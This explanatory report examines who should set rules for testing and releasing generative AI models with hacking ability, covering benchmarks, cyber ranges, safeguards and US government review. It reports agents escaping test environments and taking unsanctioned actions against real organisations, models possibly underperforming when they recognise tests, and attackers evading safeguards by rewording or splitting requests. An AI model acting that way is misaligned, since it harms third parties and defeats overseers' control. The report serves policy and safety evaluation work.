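# Who Should Set the Rules for Testing and Releasing Generative AI Models That Pose Cybersecurity Risks

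## What is being tested, and who has a say?

A generative AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text, code or images and produces similar material on request. Some of these models can now find weaknesses in software and work out how to use them to break in. This ability is usually called cyber capability, a term that also covers repairing the weaknesses. When a company releases such a model, the risk changes even for hospitals, banks and water utilities that never bought it. Governments, companies and researchers therefore disagree about who should test a model before release and who, if anyone, should be able to hold it back. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time.

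A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an outsider could use to crash it, steal data from it or take it over. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that fixes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

### Where the capability comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until they capture patterns in the data. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding it when its code is correct. They then connect it to other software, making it an agent that can plan, run programs and act on a computer.

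An AI model can become capable of hacking without being explicitly trained for it. Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to break into software, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026). The skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI, by contrast, described GPT‑5.3‑Codex as the first model it had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). A rule that applied only to models built for security work would cover OpenAI's model but not Anthropic's, which Anthropic thought too risky for general release.

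Using the skill also takes little effort. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and, in one paragraph, essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration.

AI models' cyber capabilities have improved quickly, though opinions differ on how surprising this was. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing and researching frontier models, has tracked these capabilities since 2023. In April 2026 it said that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier, and it called Mythos Preview a step up even against that trend. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the newest models roughly matched earlier forecasts.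 Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by six large developers. If he is right, there was time to write testing rules before these models arrived, and there will be time before future advances.

### One skill, two uses

A software maintainer and an attacker begin with the same work. Each reads the code, finds a flaw and builds an input that triggers it to confirm the flaw is real. The maintainer then writes a patch, while the attacker uses an exploit against someone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from either person.

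*CyberDualEval* (2026) covers this shared path with a benchmark, a fixed set of 430 tasks for comparing models. The tasks use known vulnerabilities and span three phases: analysing the flaw, producing a proof that it works, and producing an exploit. The paper also argues that such tests should serve as a release gate, a rule that can bar a developer from releasing a model, or require it to stop, depending on the result.

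The overlap makes it hard to block harmful uses by topic. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which UK AISI partly funded, argues that refusing whole topics is not enough and proposes judging each request on several features that bear on attack and defence. Bengio and colleagues point out that overly aggressive blocking also hampers defenders.

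Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, but concede that attackers could have it in the short term if developers release models carelessly. They compare AI models with fuzzers, tools that throw random input at a program until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find bugs, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The forecast comes from Anthropic, which sells the models, and it depends on how fast people can fix flaws. When Anthropic published it, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the company had found. Attackers can exploit a flaw until someone writes a patch and the machine's owner installs it.

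### Capability and safeguards

Developers use safeguards, which include trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks, to limit which of a model's capabilities a given user can access. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards turned off. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about hacking and some other subjects and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the requests passed on are harmless.

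OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trains the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, uses monitors to reroute suspicious traffic to an older model, and lets security professionals regain full access by verifying their identity.

A tester has to measure both how capable the model is with its safeguards off and how much work it takes to get past them with a technique known as a jailbreak. Anthropic reported that outsiders in a programme that paid for successful attacks spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The company does not claim that it can stop every jailbreak, but aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. A high capability score is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous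 the product on sale is until someone has tested the safeguards too. The developer can also tighten or loosen those safeguards soon after the test.

### Where in a model's life a test could come

Testing can start before training ends. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so an outsider with access to an unfinished version could warn of risks while it is still easier to change the model.

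Internal use comes next, and a rule that covers only public release does not apply to it. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its training. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was using the model heavily for coding and data generation while the general public had no access. At this stage, a thief could steal the weights, and an agent with broad access to company systems could damage them. Catching either problem requires testing the model before employees start working with it.

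The developer may next choose staged access, giving the model to a few vetted users before general release, or it may release the model to everyone straight away. Pre-deployment testing means evaluation before a developer offers the model to outside users, so strictly it comes before staged access too. In practice, staged access can serve as a further test, because the early users try the model on real systems and the developer can still withdraw it without much disruption.

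People can easily forget that updates may change a model after it passes a test, so the result may not describe the model people use later. UK AISI retested Mythos Preview in May 2026 and, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, found that cyber performance can improve within a version as well as between versions.

Finally, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time in 2026. Whether the model comes back could then depend on a new test. The developer of an open-weight model can neither withdraw it nor control its use, because anyone can download its trained parameters.

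### Five jobs

Any framework for testing, whether a law or a handshake, has to give somebody each of these jobs:

1. Writing the standard. Someone decides which abilities to measure, with what tools and how much computing power, and which results are too dangerous.
2. Running the test. This takes security expertise, access to the model, and sometimes secret information about real attackers.
3. Deciding on release. The options include release with stronger safeguards, staged access, delay and refusal.
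4. Watching after release. Someone has to look for misuse and new jailbreaks, and tell the people who need to know.
5. Answering for harm. If an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital, someone pays, or the hospital bears the loss.

Different parties can do different jobs, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from using "testing" to mean all five jobs. A government laboratory may test a model very well and still have no power over its release. Developers now do most of the third job. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

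The fifth job is the least settled. Victims can sue under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues note that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, the firms that deploy those applications, and the users. Who pays for damage also affects the other jobs, because a developer has less reason to test thoroughly if it expects others to bear the loss.

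### The parties and what they want

| Party | Knows | Controls | Stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training data, internal test results, problems during development | Weights, safeguards, choice of early users | Revenue and a lead over rivals, both of which delay puts at risk |
| Governments | Intelligence about attackers, the state of public networks | Law, public purchasing, prosecution | National security, and early use of the models themselves |
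| Third-party evaluators | Methods for probing models, often from several developers | Their own findings, but seldom their access | Fees, reputation, the next invitation |
| Standards bodies | How to write a procedure that other testers can repeat | Wording that laws and contracts may adopt | Influence, if people use the standard |
| Security researchers and maintainers | The code, and how attackers approach it | Bug reports and patches | Better tools, or blocked requests and a flood of reports |
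| Deployers, the firms that put a model into products | How customers really use it | Permissions and settings in the product | Better products, and possible liability |
| Operators of important systems | Which machines are old or hard to patch | Repairs and shutdowns | Early warning, or the damage itself |

Developers know the most about their models but also have the most mixed motives. Many of the harms fall on third parties, so a company that spends heavily on prevention bears the cost while others get the benefit. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, and add that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A common rule could help even a conscientious developer, because its competitors would have to wait too.

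Governments also have a stake in the rules, because they want both to protect their networks and to use the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum directing US security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. An agency that wants to use a powerful model may judge the risks of release differently from a water company.

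Third-party evaluators are neither the developer nor the authority that decides on release, so they have an independence that both of those lack. But they often get less access than a company's own staff, and Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find problems under such limits does not show that the risk is low.

Meserole singled out small, under-resourced operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. These organisations perhaps have the most to lose from a bad release and the least influence over it. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because they weren't worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort an attack takes.

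### Being consulted and having a vote

Proposals in this field often promise a "multi-stakeholder" process, which can mean either consultation or shared authority. In a consultation, many parties give advice and one party decides. Under shared authority, the decision needs some agreed level of support from the other parties, who may have votes, board seats or a veto. One way to tell which kind a proposal offers is to check what happens when a participant objects.

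The *International AI Safety Report* is a good example of consultation. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts. The writers considered the comments but kept full discretion over the text. That suits a scientific summary, but if decisions about releasing a model worked the same way, a hospital could only submit comments, which the decision-makers would be free to reject.

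Anthropic left the matter open in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), its announcement of limited access to Mythos Preview. The company wrote that developers, software firms, researchers, maintainers and governments all had "essential roles to play", and suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually take over the work. It did not propose giving this body a say over Anthropic's releases.

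### From voluntary promises to a restricted model

US policy began with promises from seven companies, which agreed in July 2023 to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The commitments included security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

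Part of this soon became compulsory. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of certain powerful models share their safety-test results with the government, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported. The order required companies to report results but left release decisions to them. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service observes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

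President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* says he did so because the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and official language moved from "safety", which had included keeping AI in line with human values, to "security", which refers to threats such as cyberattacks and so suits cyber testing at least as well. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI continued to evaluate models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

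Developers meanwhile applied their own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber capability, the first of its models to receive that rating, and released it to paying customers with extra safeguards. On 7 April Anthropic went further, saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to large technology firms and other organisations so they could repair their software first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that the main worry was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks.

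In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this a departure from how developers had released proprietary frontier models until then. It also made cyber risk central to the debate about release. Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model, but it made the decision itself and chose which organisations would get early access. Early in May, Axios noted reports that the Trump administration was considering government clearance of new models before release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers are asked to submit to a government review but can decline.

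## What can a cyber test before release show?

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of what the model did in tests, and a government that reviews new models has to rely on tests too. A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry out at least that attack under those conditions. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or a few more tries.

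### Questions and puzzles

The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. In a slightly more practical version, the model turns a plain-English instruction into a command that a computer can run. A model that fails is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, but a pass means little, because a model may be able to explain how an attack works without being able to carry it out.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately weak system, and the model has to break in to read it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Passing shows that the model has one skill in isolation,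 whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Failing is some evidence that the model can't manage a longer attack that needs the same skill, if the tester allowed it a reasonable number of tokens.

The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. UK AISI reports how often a single attempt succeeds. OpenAI reports the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 12 independent attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.7¹²). A rule that barred any model scoring above 50% would block this model under OpenAI's method but not under UK AISI's.

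### Flaws in real software

More realistic tests use programs that people run. Some give the model a known flaw to exploit. ExploitBench, for example, has 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 points for each according to how much control the model gains. A pass is strong evidence that the model can write an exploit, because testers can check whether the exploit works. But the model starts with a description of the flaw, while a real attacker might have to find the flaw first.

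A model can fail a cyber test because of how the test was built. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws but estimates that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of takeover it requires. A perfect hacker would therefore score about 65%, so if a regulator set its danger threshold at 70%, no model could reach it.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. The difference was clearer on newer, harder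 tests.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. The best models already scored close to the maximum on every public benchmark it knew of for this, so it counted the flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. Reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of this rise may be due to funding, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations looking for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

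The case of curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer program, supports the sceptics. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

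If that is right, Anthropic's decision to restrict the model looks better than if both skills had improved sharply at once. Attackers went without a large improvement in writing exploits, while defenders outside the programme could still find many flaws with older models. But those defenders also went without the model's help in writing exploits, and a working exploit is the best way to confirm that a reported flaw is real.

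Testers can also have a model look for flaws that nobody knows about. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. The older GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same challenges and did not identify them, so this is better evidence of progress in finding flaws than the disclosure counts. Such a discovery also makes it hard to dispute that the test was realistic. When a model finds nothing, as with curl, the result is ambiguous because the software may have few flaws left.

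### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers that the model can attack from start to finish. UK AISI built one named The Last Ones, which simulates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial equipment.

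UK AISI planted weaknesses in both of these ranges but left no deliberate way into its hardest one, Zero Energy. The network belongs to a fictional research company and follows many recommended defensive practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help.

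| Range | Model | Results published | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
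| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from ARY News, and the run counts for Zero Energy come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because a model that succeeds in all 12 runs very probably has a true success rate above 75% on that network.

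The attacks were also cheap. According to Constantin, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical", a cyber rating above the "High" that OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

This doesn't mean that the models could break into any company for $168. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats in UK AISI's technical report. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. On the other hand,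 Zero Energy had none of the old machines and careless users that real networks often have.

A pass on a range shows that a model can complete a whole attack on a network defended to that standard when nobody is responding to the attack. A fail may only mean that the model got stuck early. The early version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in the office part of the network, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial part.

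Good ranges take a long time to build. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the two models solved it the first time the institute tested them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected it to last a lot longer. Once a model solves a range on every run, the range can't show how much more the model could do, or whether the next model is better.

### How much does the model help a person?

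Most attackers are people, and they will use a model as a tool. Uplift studies are used to estimate how much the model helps them. Researchers recruit participants of similar skill, give a random half of them access to the model, set everyone the same task and compare the results.

If the comparison group has only a search engine, the study measures the benefit of AI in general, whereas giving that group last year's best model measures the benefit of the new release, which is more useful for deciding whether to release it. A large difference between the groups means that the new model could help people become capable attackers who aren't now. A small difference is weak reassurance, because the participants may have been bad at using the model, and criminals will have months to practise.

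Uplift studies still seem necessary, even though models like GPT-6.2 Astra can attack a network alone. UK AISI did not measure help to human attackers in Zero Energy, as Zorz points out, and it thought that a person steering the model could improve the results. A skilled partner might matter most against harder targets that security teams are watching. But uplift studies are slow. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, which is too little time to recruit participants and run a decent human trial.

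### Attacking the safeguards

UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the product. Attacking the safeguards is called red-teaming. A successful jailbreak reveals a weakness that the developer can try to fix, but failed attempts show only that these testers didn't find one with the methods they used.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the fixes still work.

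Suppose testers try harder still and all *n* of their attempts fail. They can then put an upper bound on *p*, the chance that a single attempt gets through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and any higher value would make the observed result even less likely.

Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A popular model receives an enormous number of requests, and at that rate ten million attempts would produce 30,000 successes. To lower the bound to one success in ten million attempts, the testers would need 30 million failures in a row.

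The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But that limit holds only if attackers behave like the testers, choosing their attempts from the same range of ideas and learning nothing from one attempt to the next. Real attackers adapt, so the limit is too low for them. They study each refusal, change the wording, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces and try methods that didn't exist at the time of the test. Once one of them finds a jailbreak that works, everyone who has a copy may succeed almost every time until the developer blocks it.

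Hours of effort can't go into the formula either, because they aren't independent attempts. Outsiders spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but they may have spent many of those hours on the same few ideas.

The formula leaves out that developers can watch for repeated attempts and act against the account, which means a real attacker may never get 1,000 tries. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A good test would therefore attack the whole system, including monitoring and account checks, and record how long the developer takes to notice.

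### Why a low score may be wrong

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, and the institute expected it to do better with more. A criminal trying to extort money from a hospital might pay for those extra tokens. A test report should at least give the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts, so readers can judge how hard the testers tried.

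A model may also behave differently in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a capability test might do worse than it could, and one that recognises a safeguard test might refuse more than it normally would. Both errors make the model look safer than it is. A working exploit, by contrast, is hard to produce by accident. Regulators therefore have good reason to trust alarming results more than comforting ones, and to want realistic tests that a model can't easily identify.

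A test before release can also miss capabilities that come from tools people add later. A harness is the software around a model that plans its work, gives it tools, checks its output and coordinates several copies. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, argues that capability comes from the whole engineered system, not the model alone, and notes that harnesses are becoming more important for cybersecurity. Someone could build a better harness a month after the test and get much more out of the same model. Testers can allow for this by using the best harness they can find and leaving a margin for improvement, but they have to guess how large that margin should be.

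### Compared with what?

Whether to release a model depends partly on what help attackers can already get elsewhere, which even a perfect test of that model can't show. If they can get the same help elsewhere, holding the model back achieves little and keeps it from defenders. The startup AISLE made the right sort of comparison when it claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw when shown the right piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the models were equal.

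Government testers make such comparisons. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), worked with UK AISI in July 2026 to study Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model's ExploitBench results with those of other models and includes 95% confidence intervals. The intervals matter because a small gap between two models may be noise.

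These comparisons go out of date quickly, both because open-weight models follow the leaders after a delay and because the leaders themselves keep improving. A model that would have been uniquely dangerous when tested may be unremarkable within months. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

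If each developer may release any model that is only slightly more capable than its rivals' models, every release can pass the test while the total risk keeps rising. A tester should therefore report both how the model compares with those already available and what it can do in absolute terms.

### When the test does the damage

To measure what a model can do, testers ask it to carry out cyberattacks, often with its safeguards off. In the summer of 2026, such tests went wrong at several companies. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agent also accessed four other public services during the same test, as Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

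Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed escapes of their own. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there could have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. The researchers have to guess, which suggests that the monitoring was poor.

Government testers who specialise in dangerous models had trouble too. In August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without being told to. The agents did not need to escape, because the institute had deliberately given them access to the open internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos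 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI did not think the actions had caused any real-world harm.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests, and it was resuming most of the work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The institute had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Taking it away makes the test safer, but the model may then show less of what it can do.

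In October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on the problem, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). CISA helps to protect civilian networks. The document uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for AI, and so calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. It defines near-misses separately so that companies can learn from them too.

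The ten practices, all voluntary, cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the technical advice is standard security practice. NIST, NSA and CISA want testers to give an agent only the access it needs, allow connections only to approved addresses, send that traffic through a monitored gateway and build a quick way to stop the agent. More unusually, they advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test environment. Zero Energy's misconfigured router shows that this is sensible. After an incident, the agencies want testers to check the containment before restarting, tell the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

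The agencies also want people involved in checking the controls. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress earlier that month that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there was too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying on AI alone and want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

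Australia followed on 12 November with the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It covers tests in which agents can run code, use passwords or reach networks, and tests in which someone has weakened the model's safeguards. The directorate advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, issue credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns them not to rely only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Testers can hardly do so in a capability test, because they have often switched the safeguards off and a prompt works only if the model follows it.

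Neither document is binding. This matters for any proposal to require testing before release, because more tests by more organisations would create more chances for an agent to escape its test environment. A law requiring tests would probably also have to require secure test environments, which would raise the cost of testing and could shut out smaller evaluators.

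## How does the US government test models now?

US government testing is voluntary for developers. They can sign an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, use the review that President Trump ordered in June 2026, or do both. CAISI looks at several kinds of national security risk, while the June review covers only cyber capability. The NSA, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the leading role in the June review.

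### What developers give CAISI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the 2025 AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before releasing it to the public. Developers often provide a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. If a test needs secret information, CAISI can run it in a classified environment. It can also test the model again after release. The developer may improve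 the product in response, but it doesn't have to.

By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests from both before and after release, and NIST gives no breakdown, so it is hard to tell how many came early enough to affect a release.

The public learns little about the results. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still came out in July. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

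Meta was the last holdout among the major US developers. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 24 June 2026) described the administration's efforts to get the company to submit its models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) suggested that a deal was close. Neither side appears to have announced a signature since. Meta has dealt with the White House on AI safety in other ways, but those dealings don't commit it to giving CAISI a model.

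### A new name and an old budget

ABC News confirms that CAISI has a new name, shortened to CAISSI, but is the same body. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the change followed an order Trump signed on 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has also been acting director since then. OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

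It is also unclear who CAISI works for. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

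Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. White House officials may take a warning more seriously from their own staff, but outsiders would have less reason to trust a clean result, especially if CAISI publishes nothing they can check.

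### How the June order works

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber capability. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
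2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get the model early, mainly to defend important systems.

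In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the partners. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) instead describes them as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, whether the public gets it on 2 October or in December.

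The partners can use the model to repair their systems before everyone else gets access, but the order sets no minimum length for this period. The order also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer could offer three days.

The order also directs CISA to make it easier for small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These are the sort of organisations Meserole worried about, but the order doesn't guarantee any of them a place among the trusted partners.

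Section 3 does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. Officials can warn the developer and start preparing their own defences, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. The section's last clause states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

This clause only stops officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could still try to find the power in another statute. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt pressured into a "voluntary" review could not sue under it.

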